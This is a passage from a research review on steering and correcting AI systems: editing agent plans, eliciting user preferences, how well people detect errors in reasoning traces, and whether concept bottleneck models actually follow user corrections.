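| Exchange currency | Plan puts two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Plan never looks up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Plan ends with a step the agent can't do | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
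| Book flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good plan, but the agent picks the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency job, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it made the first transaction and skipped the second. Splitting the step in two would fix this. A tutorial had explained the rule and the interface had a button for splitting steps, but the run still failed for about nine in ten of the people who could edit the plan. People who could step in only during execution could not add the missing step, and all of them failed.

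The plan for the alarm job was already perfect. Letting people edit it but not control its execution cut the success rate from 95% to 75%. Across all six jobs, people who could edit plans made them slightly worse on average.

Control over execution helped most with the trip, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could spot this by comparing the two. None of the differences between the four averages was statistically significant.

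Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. During execution, people specified an action themselves 445 times and gave feedback in words 254 times.

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They counted trust as well calibrated if someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one, which happened about half the time in every group. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. This measure of calibration is a little harsh, because the flawed credit card plan worked in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. But most people also trusted the currency plan, which never worked without editing.

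Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and stepping in during execution took more effort. People were less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in.

### When most plans are already good

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model by the standards of late 2026. Newer models write fewer bad plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, three models each wrote plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the program couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5.

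This makes editing less useful, because there are fewer bad plans to rescue and more good ones to spoil. Suppose a fraction *f* of plans are faulty. Editing rescues a fraction *r* of the runs with faulty plans and ruins a fraction *d* of the runs with good ones. The overall success rate then changes by

*f r − (1 − f) d*

and editing helps on average only if *f* is greater than *d / (r + d)*. The currency job suggests a value of about 0.10 for *r*. The alarm job suggests 0.20 for *d*, in which case more than 67% of plans would have to be faulty before editing paid off. The flight job, where the drop was smaller and could be due to chance, suggests 0.06, which lowers the threshold to 38%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unusable plans, 67 in 200 or 34%, is below both.

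This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different tasks, and better models would also change *r* and *d*. A better agent might make sense of a clumsy edit, so that fewer good plans are ruined, but the few mistakes it still makes may be harder for people to notice. The calculation does show that an editing tool needs to be tested on good plans as well as bad ones, because a study that uses only flawed plans can't measure the harm that edits do to good ones.

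Some of the harm may come from making people edit a plan before they have seen any of it run. One participant in He and colleagues' experiment mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine, and suggested planning, testing, observing and then going back to planning. The experiment didn't allow this, since nobody could change the plan once it had started to run.

### More ways to edit

Better editing tools might also help. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* tests this with AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a plan for several agents as a dependency graph. Each box is a subtask for an agent that specialises in code, maths, web search or common sense.

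Thirteen people from an industrial research lab used two versions of the system to repair plans, many of them flawed, for answering questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. In the basic version, they could edit the plan's boxes and arrows by hand, or describe a change in words and have the model rewrite the whole plan. The full version could also rewrite just one part when asked, and split or merge boxes for them.

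People got 37 of 52 answers right with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the full one. The study is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped, though people found edits less mentally demanding in the full version. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and people checked less as they went on. They recomputed figures and inspected intermediate results early on, but later tended to accept any output that looked plausible, even though most had described themselves as careful checkers. Making edits easier doesn't help much if the hard part is checking whether an edit was right.

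A second experiment took the users out. The researchers broke correct plans in known ways, such as removing a step, and gave a model written instructions for undoing the damage. They then ran the repaired plans for maths questions:

| How the model revised the plan | Correct answers, all repairs | Correct answers, adding a missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84% | 86% |
| Rewrote one part, seeing only that part | 55% | 13% |
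| Rewrote one part, seeing the whole plan | 66% | 38% |
| Wrote a list of edits for a program to apply | 55% | 27% |

Rewriting the whole plan worked best in these tests, and it rarely changed anything it shouldn't have. When the model rewrote only one part, the rest of the plan always stayed the same, which is normally what a user wants. But a new step often produces something that later steps need to use, and the model couldn't change those steps to use it. Some people in the user study, however, were afraid of rewriting the whole plan. One compared it to rolling dice and avoided it for fear that it would "blow up" the plan.

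The instructions in this experiment already said what to fix. The researchers also tested 51 of the faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written on its own. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, played the user and had to find the fault before it could describe a repair. When the whole plan was rewritten, 62% of the maths plans gave the right answer, compared with 84% when the instructions were correct from the start. Across all 51 plans, including those for questions that needed web searches, about 39% did. These plans often had several interconnected faults, so the difficulty of finding them doesn't fully explain the drop.

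### Asking users what they want

Users can also correct a system by telling it what they want, which doesn't require them to find a mistake. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that collects this information before any work begins. Someone might ask for a website to sell smart lighting without knowing how to specify one. The system works like this:

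1. A model divides the request into a tree. The five main branches cover areas such as core functions, business rules and user experience, and each has smaller topics below it.
2. It takes one topic and asks closed questions about it. The user picks or ranks options, or answers that they don't know or don't care.
3. It summarises the answers as a preference and adds this to everything the user has said so far.
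4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit. When one user chose to let guests do everything on a site as long as their work carried a guest mark, the model replaced a topic about managing guests with one about managing the marks.
5. When no topics are left, a model writes a requirements document, which a coding agent can use to build the site.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues took 37 real websites and had a model write a detailed description of each one, which they treated as what the user wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a user who had this description, lacked technical expertise, and began with a vague request. The score was the fraction of the requirements in the description that the final document met.

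| Model | Coding agent, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Asking questions didn't help by itself. With two of the three models, a free conversation produced worse documents than no conversation. Closed questions added only 4.7 percentage points to GPT-5's score for core functions. Carrying the answers forward and revising the tree added at least another 11.7. The researchers also trained a small model to avoid questions that users answered with "don't care", but its overall score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536.

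The benefit looks much smaller in the finished websites, which are what matter to users. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from two sets of documents, one written without asking the user anything and one written using the tree. Using the tree raised the sites' score from 0.338 to 0.656 when the same model judged them, but only from 0.453 to 0.520 when people did. The people scored only the sites that ran successfully, so the two comparisons may not cover the same sites.

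The simulated user may also be easier to help than a real one. Its answers matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, not far below the 72% agreement among the annotators. But it always had a complete description of the desired result, and real users often work that out as they go. The study had only one real user, who worked through ten cases, also from written descriptions. The scores rose as this person answered more questions.

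One of those cases was a tool for monitoring how fast websites load. The person didn't understand the first questions, which covered measures such as the time to the first byte. The model then asked simpler questions with a recommended option, and the person accepted the recommendation in two out of three. Accepting it is sensible when you can't answer the question, but the resulting choices are the model's and give it no information about what the user wants. Zhou and colleagues also warn that preferences built up this way could magnify an early misunderstanding.

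### Deciding when to ask

Every question an agent asks takes some of the user's time. *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) presents SteER, a research agent with an explicit rule for when to interrupt the user. SteER investigates a question by dividing it into narrower ones. Before it pursues a new set of these, it can pause and let the user choose among them or suggest others.

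SteER pauses if the expected gain from asking is greater than the cost of interrupting. The cost is

*C = C₀ (1 + p / T)*

where *C₀* is how much the user dislikes interruptions, *p* is the number of times SteER has already paused in this line of research, and *T* is roughly how many questions the user will tolerate there. The gain comes from the branches that SteER expects the user to drop. For each of these, SteER takes the computing cost it would save and subtracts the value it would lose. A branch is more valuable if it covers the user's interests, a neglected topic or new information.

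Suppose SteER is researching iron supplements for the man in his sixties, and each new branch costs 0.8 to explore. It scores the value of a branch on athletes at 0.2 and one on pregnancy at 0.3, and predicts that he would drop both. Asking him would then gain (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.1. If *C₀* is 0.7 and SteER hasn't interrupted him yet, asking costs 0.7, so it asks. If *T* is 1, asking again in the same line of research costs 1.4, so SteER would continue without asking, even if the gain were again 1.1.

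SteER's rule for deciding when to ask the user is designed to save work on poor branches, which isn't quite the same as finding out what the user wants. It predicts that the user will drop a branch only if the branch looks clearly worse than the best one, after allowing for uncertainty. If the estimates for all the branches are very uncertain, it predicts that the user will keep them all. The expected gain from asking is then zero, so SteER doesn't ask, although the user's answer may be most informative in this case.

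Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions, again with a model playing the user. The simulated user had a checklist of five to eight things the report should cover, and the researchers graded the report against the same checklist. SteER scored 85.7 out of 100, and the best competing system scored 79.5. With *C₀* set to 0.7, SteER paused fewer than three times per report on average. When interruptions carried no penalty, it typically paused about ten times, and its reports matched the checklist even better.

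The competing system had a full written description of the user, while SteER began with only its first sentence. Ai and colleagues take this as a sign that SteER does well with little information. But SteER could learn what was on the checklist from the simulated user's choices, and the competitor never had access to it. Giving the competitor the checklist at the start would be a more informative comparison, because it would show whether asking users partway through works better than asking them for a list of requirements first.

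Twelve graduate students also compared 58 pairs of finished reports and judged that SteER's report served the user's interests better in 86% to 90% of cases. Their judgments are useful support because the grading model's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.34). But the students judged the reports on behalf of an invented user, and none of them had steered the system. Ai and colleagues note that real users may contradict themselves, give vague answers or give up.

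### Supplying intent and finding mistakes

Most of these results fit the explanation that corrections help most when users supply something only they know, and least when they have to find a mistake in expert work. The man asking about iron can easily say that he is in his sixties, but he probably doesn't have the training to notice that a trial was badly designed.

The experiment by He and colleagues fits this fairly well. Few people repaired the currency plan, which required applying a technical rule about how the agent read plans. Somewhat more corrected the itinerary, which they only had to compare with the request. But the difference is small (a gain of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 to 13), and the request came from the researchers, so nobody was supplying private knowledge. Most people didn't notice that the itinerary was wrong, even though everything they needed was on the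 screen.

The AMBIPOM experiments also fit this pattern, since repairs worked better when the instructions already described what was wrong. The largest gains came in the work of Zhou and colleagues and in SteER, where users only expressed preferences.

Those large gains come almost entirely from simulated users, who know exactly what they want and never get tired, while the disappointing results come mostly from real people. Some of the apparent difference between supplying intent and finding mistakes could therefore come from comparing simulated users with real ones. The modest gain that human judges saw in the websites also suggests this. Real people did produce better results with AI Chains, but its designers had already divided the task well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to study real users working on their own tasks, with a system that both lacks information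 about the user's preferences and makes mistakes, and measure how often users fix each problem.

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports a result that the explanation doesn't predict. Its method helps non-experts repair flawed programs written by language models, a job that should be hopeless for them if the explanation is right. The method divides a program into pieces that each handle one subtask. To find divisions that make repair feasible and quick, the researchers recorded how well people repaired programs divided in different ways, and used these records as examples for a model that criticises, improves and ranks possible divisions. In 177 hours of human study, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems with this help and worked 3.3 times as fast. They did as well as experts who had no help.

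People can sometimes fix expert work, and two differences from He and colleagues' experiment may explain why. Wen and colleagues chose how to divide programs based on how well the divisions helped people make repairs, while He and colleagues used whatever structure the model gave its plans. Programs are also unusually easy to test. Competitive programming problems normally come with sample inputs and correct outputs, so a person can change a piece and run the program to see whether the change worked. People editing a plan for the currency agent had to commit to their changes before anything ran. If testing is what made the difference, the result may not carry over to a summary of iron trials, because a summary can't be tested this way.

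## Does showing the steps help people catch errors?

People have to read a summary of iron trials closely to find its mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people find mistakes by showing them a model's steps, sometimes with an error in one, and asking what is wrong.

Besides localisation, these experiments use three main measures. Detection means noticing that a trace contains an error. A false alarm means reporting an error in a trace that has none. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

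Suppose three people each read 20 traces. Ten are sound, and the other ten each have one bad step out of five, which makes the final answer wrong.

| | Careful reader | Suspicious reader | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: faulty traces flagged | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Localisation: right step named | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms: sound traces flagged | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
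| Overreliance: wrong answers accepted | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct judgments overall | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Unlike a trusting reader, who accepts every trace, a suspicious reader flags them all and guesses which step is wrong. In a study that measured only detection, the suspicious reader would score higher than a careful one. False alarms also do harm when users can edit the steps, because someone may "fix" a step that was right, just as people's edits spoiled some good plans in He and colleagues' experiment.

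### Six formats for the same problem

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a solution. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several passages, and kept 27 problems that the model got right in all six formats. For nine of these problems, they planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants each read all six versions of one problem, some with errors and some without.

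| Format | Right step found | False alarms | Overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority vote among five chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then its solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People found the faulty step most often and raised the fewest false alarms when they read a plain chain of thought. When they read a plan followed by its solution, they found the faulty step far less often and raised more than twice as many false alarms, yet this format got the most votes as the overall favourite. With ordered subproblems, the format closest to steerable AI, people found the faulty step nearly as often as with the chain of thought but raised the most false alarms. This format also got the most votes for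 making errors easy to locate.

Some of these differences depend on only a few people's judgments. Each person judged one trace per format, so no format had more than 50 judgments, divided between faulty and sound traces. If about half were sound, the difference in false alarms between the chain of thought and the subproblems comes from roughly three judgments. The difference in localisation between the chain of thought and the plan is about ten judgments, which is harder to attribute to chance. The plan format won the overall vote by only 13 people to 11. Participants were partly right about what helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people chose the chain of thought than any other.

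The traces averaged fewer than four steps, which most people can follow without much structure. All the errors were planted, and the participants came from classes at one university. For the questions that combine facts, only the subproblem and template formats had planted errors, so the localisation scores for those two formats cover a different mix of problems from the rest. Each format came from a different prompt, so the traces differed in wording and length as well as structure.

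*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format designed for checking. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, so a reader could check it without reading the rest of the trace. Clicking on part of a step highlighted the earlier parts it relied on. A reader who found a mistake could describe it at that step, and the model would redo the later steps. Eighty people each checked solutions that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had written for four maths problems. Two of the solutions were wrong because of mistakes the model itself had made.

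| | Linked, self-contained steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, but the differences in performance were not. With the linked steps, 13 of 37 people caught at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of 43 with the ordinary chain. The correction scores cover only the people who caught one. Accepting all four solutions would have scored 0.50, and on average neither group did much better.

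The model's output was about three times as long in the new format, partly because of hidden tags and partly because each step repeated the context it needed. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure.

### Reasoning or just the answer

Both of those studies compared one kind of reasoning with another. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether people do better when they see a model's reasoning than when they don't. They gave 559 people ten logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions, with help from a model that answered five of the ten correctly. One group saw only the model's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third group saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

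| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups used the same model, GPT-5, so their results are easy to compare. The summary raised trust but not performance. People who saw the full reasoning did worse than either of the other groups but were just as sure of themselves. However, Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for this third group because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning. They chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but the quality of the reasoning may have differed, and the hidden answer may also have affected the results. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a summary doesn't help than that full reasoning does harm.

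People can also rely too much on a model when they see only its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

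### The errors people miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of error in a model's reasoning about moral questions. They showed 800 online workers each a picture, a short description of a situation, and the model's verdict on whether something in it was acceptable. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. The last column below counts people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust highly.

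| Reasoning | Reported an error | Missed it and relied on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Leaves out a needed step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details, which appear in the text, because readers have to know what should have been there. For the same reason, Elicit's users can't see from the trace that a paper is missing. Six AI models given the same task were also worst at spotting omissions. Omissions were the most common fault in the models' own reasoning, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations that Park and colleagues examined. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, so not every missed omission was necessarily a lapse.

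People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82), and people who agreed or trusted more tended to report fewer errors. Those who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who noticed one gave an average rating of 1.99. The workers answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have made them agree less. These results therefore don't show that people examine reasoning less carefully when they like its conclusion.

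The effect of tone is clearer, because the researchers varied it at random. With confident wording, such as "it is evident that", people reported errors in 40.5% of the traces, counting both sound and faulty ones. The figure was 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Confident wording didn't change how much people trusted the system. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a study of 68 people checking facts, it did raise trust, and it also made people more likely to take the model's advice. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference.

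### Long traces and automatic flags

The traces in these experiments were mostly short, but a reasoning model can write a hundred steps or more. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users about how they dealt with a flawed trace. Some began with the model's plan, some went to the key assumptions and results, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. The users found the trace too long and had trouble following it where the model went back to revise something. Some looked up claims on the web.

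The group then built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspect steps. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It compares factual claims with web search results and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The interface marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps rely on them. A mathematics student with little knowledge of AI tried it on a calculation with 97 steps. She started at the final answer and followed the red path back to a subtraction that required borrowing from the thousands digit, which the model never reduced.

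On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, when simply asked to look for errors, caught 66% of the faulty steps, and 43% of its flags were correct. At its measured rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 steps in a 100-step trace with ten faulty steps, and eight of those flags would be correct. A user who checked only the flagged steps would review 26 steps instead of 100, but would have to reject 18 false flags and would miss two errors.

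In a study by Chen and colleagues, sixteen people tried the tool and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that they found more errors with it. This matters because people's preferences have often not matched how well they performed.

Flags can also give false reassurance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. They missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions. Summaries were easier to read but could hide mistakes. A new interface linked the user's requirements to the relevant steps and put a green tick beside each requirement it classified as met. The interface made people more confident, especially when they were wrong, and some of the ticks were mistaken. Someone using ReasonDiag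 might similarly assume that a step without a red mark is sound.

### Studies that found a benefit

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) helped students find more errors by changing only the layout. They gave 125 students solutions to school maths problems, most with a planted error. Some students read the reasoning as ordinary text, and others saw the same reasoning in one of three interactive displays. Students reading ordinary text found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. This rose to 79.3% when the display highlighted key information and revealed one step at a time, 80.1% when it looked like computer code, and 85.2% when it was a graph linking each result to the numbers behind it.

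The improvement in locating errors is convincing because guessing rarely finds the right step. The study provides much less evidence about false alarms, since nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more than the 85.6% that students achieved with the graph.

These results may not conflict with the less encouraging ones. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, whereas Lim and colleagues and Schröppel had the model write different reasoning for each format. A layout that makes connections easier to see could help people catch errors even if extra plans and restated premises hinder them.

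Subquestions can also help by testing whether the model has the facts its answer depends on. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) asked a model questions such as who the mother is of the businessman who co-founded a particular software company. They also asked it separately who the businessman was and who his mother was. Fifty people then predicted whether the model's original answer was right, on a set of questions where it was right half the time.

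In a study by Xie and colleagues, people who saw only a question and a model's answer correctly predicted whether the answer was right 58.2% of the time. Adding subquestions and the model's answers to them raised this to 63.5%, but the subquestions alone didn't help. The subanswers were informative because the model got 85% of them right when its main answer was right, and only 64% when it was wrong. The benefit depended on having good subquestions. With three other automatic methods of writing them, people's accuracy was between 53.1% and 58.3%, no real improvement on seeing the answer alone. The researchers asked the model the subquestions separately, so the study supports cross-examining a model rather than reading the steps it took.

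Two experiments with data-analysis assistants also found benefits, though neither was mainly about catching planted errors. *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2025) tested 84 people and found that showing the chain of thought improved their "representational fidelity", roughly how accurately they understood what the assistant's output represented. Any effect on task performance appeared to come through this better understanding. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that people opened on request. Among its 96 participants, opening explanations on request reduced unnecessary mental effort, which helped performance.

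### Experts and working agents

Most studies of professionals doing their own work are small and observational. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, who said they checked agents' work by sampling it and using rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything. It also covers a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. Expertise may help people recognise an error, but only if they look at the step that contains it.

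People who check an agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect that caused no visible failure. They sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

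People overseeing an agent often have to work out what to test, and seeing every step the agent took doesn't show them what to test. For example, if an agent writes a program that reads every date correctly except 29 February, the program will work on most data, and a user who tests it on last month's sales won't find the fault. The non-experts in Wen and colleagues' study had an easier job, because competitive programming problems normally come with tests.

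### What a check costs

A plausible reason for much of this is that people check steps when checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance partly as a choice in which people weigh what they gain from examining an explanation against the work it takes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation has to help people verify the answer, and that many explanations increase trust without doing so.

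Suppose missing an error would waste an hour of a user's time, and a step has a 2% chance of being wrong. Checking that step is worth at most 1.2 minutes (60 × 0.02), even if the check always works. Opening a linked passage and reading two sentences may be worthwhile, but redoing a statistical analysis isn't. If the model improves so that only 0.2% of steps are wrong, the check is worth about seven seconds. The user will sensibly accept almost every step without checking it, including the few that are wrong. The calculation changes if an error could do far more harm than wasting an hour, as it might in medicine.

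Length and expertise both affect how much effort checking takes. Students can check a line of school arithmetic in seconds, which may be why they found so many of the errors planted in the studies by Lim and colleagues and by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues. Checking an argument in a law school admissions question may take as much thought as answering it. Schröppel tried to make each step easier to check, but the extra text made the whole trace more work to read. None of these experiments varied length, expertise and checking effort together, so the explanation fits their results but still needs a direct test.

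A source gives people something to check against besides their own knowledge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people fact-checking AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when fact-checking. It proposed showing arguments on both sides, or combining explanations with retrieved passages.

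For the man asking about iron supplements, this favours a step such as "the participants were pregnant women", linked to the relevant sentence in the trial report. He can confirm it in seconds without medical training. A step such as "the risk of bias is acceptable" is just as easy to read, but a link to the whole report won't help him much because he would need to know how to judge a trial. If the system has left out a trial, no step will link to it, so checking the links won't reveal the omission.

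## If a user corrects a step, does the model follow the correction?

When the man asking about iron supplements crosses out the trial in pregnant women, the model may still give the same answer, because it can draw on his original question, leftover text from earlier steps and its training. A correction may matter less when the model has more information to use besides the corrected step.

### When the answer has to go through the step

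In a concept bottleneck model, the answer can depend on nothing except the steps. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. One network, *g*, turns the image *x* into scores *c* for ten things radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second network, *f*, turns those scores into a grade *y*:

*c = g(x)*, then *y = f(c)*

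Suppose, for simplicity, that the network *f* computes the grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs, and that *g* has scored both at 2. The grade is then 2.2. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade falls to 1.2. Nothing else in the image can keep the grade at 2.2, because *f* never receives the image.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with radiologists' scores. Correcting two of the ten scores reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

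How much corrections help depends on how the developer trains the two networks. When Koh and colleagues trained them separately, the grades were slightly less accurate without corrections but the most accurate once all ten scores were corrected. When they trained both together and put little weight on the scores' accuracy, correcting the scores made the grades slightly worse. This supports Ought's warning that parts trained together for the final result may stop performing their individual functions.

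A model that identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, gave a similar result. Joint training cut its error rate from 24.0% to 19.9%, but corrections then failed to reduce its errors, even though the model predicted the attributes at least as accurately as the separately trained version. Koh and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had to translate each yes-or-no correction into a raw score. A version that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its error rate was higher, at 22.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that corrections will work just because a step is usually right.

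### Information hidden in a step

Corrections can backfire because a score may contain more information than its label describes, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example in which a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit is a 3 and whether it is a 4.

If all ten digits are equally common, the true values of these concepts settle the answer for two digits in ten. The other eight are half odd and half even, so the model has to guess. The best possible accuracy is

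*0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%*

When a model's concepts are scores between 0 and 1, a score can carry extra information that is lost when a user corrects it. Suppose an 8 scores 0.04 on "is it a 3?", because the shapes are similar, and a 7 scores 0.01. A second network, which uses these scores to decide whether the digit is odd or even, can learn that 0.04 suggests an even number. A user who changes the 8's score to 0 is right, since the digit isn't a 3, but the model may then answer "odd" because the correction removed the hint that the digit was even.

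*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy that the true concepts allow. If the digit model scored 75%, its leakage would be 15 percentage points. Scores can also leak information about each other, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls interconcept leakage. For example, a bone-spur score might also contain information about the joint space, and correcting the score would remove that information.

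*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including training the two networks separately and rounding every score to yes or no. Doing both prevents leakage, but the model then loses any useful information that the named concepts don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that developers don't have to give up this information. Leakage can be harmless if corrections leave the extra information in place and training rewards the model for doing well when all the concepts have been corrected.

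But real users rarely correct everything. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird models with 50 named concepts and a separate channel for extra information, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model did worse at some point partway through than with no corrections at all. When Verghese and colleagues added a training penalty for any correction that increased the error, that fell to 51.4% of orders.

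The harm was usually small, and a user would probably correct the most important mistakes first instead of choosing at random. The likely cause is that correcting one concept but not related ones can produce a combination that was absent from the second network's training data. The same kind of mismatch can occur in written steps, for example if a user changes "pregnant women" to "older men" in a summary but leaves a later sentence about the second trimester.

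### A language model built around concepts

The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of readable concepts just before its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, explains that the model's score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added. The company says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. It also says that the loss in performance from the concept layer doesn't grow as models get larger.

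The concepts don't form a strict bottleneck, so when a user turns down a supplied concept, the same information can still reach the output another way. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated March 2026), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive, describes about 33,000 concepts that the company supplied, another 100,000 that the model developed in training, and a residual for everything else. Like steering vectors, these controls adjust topics and tendencies rather than correct a particular claim. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%.

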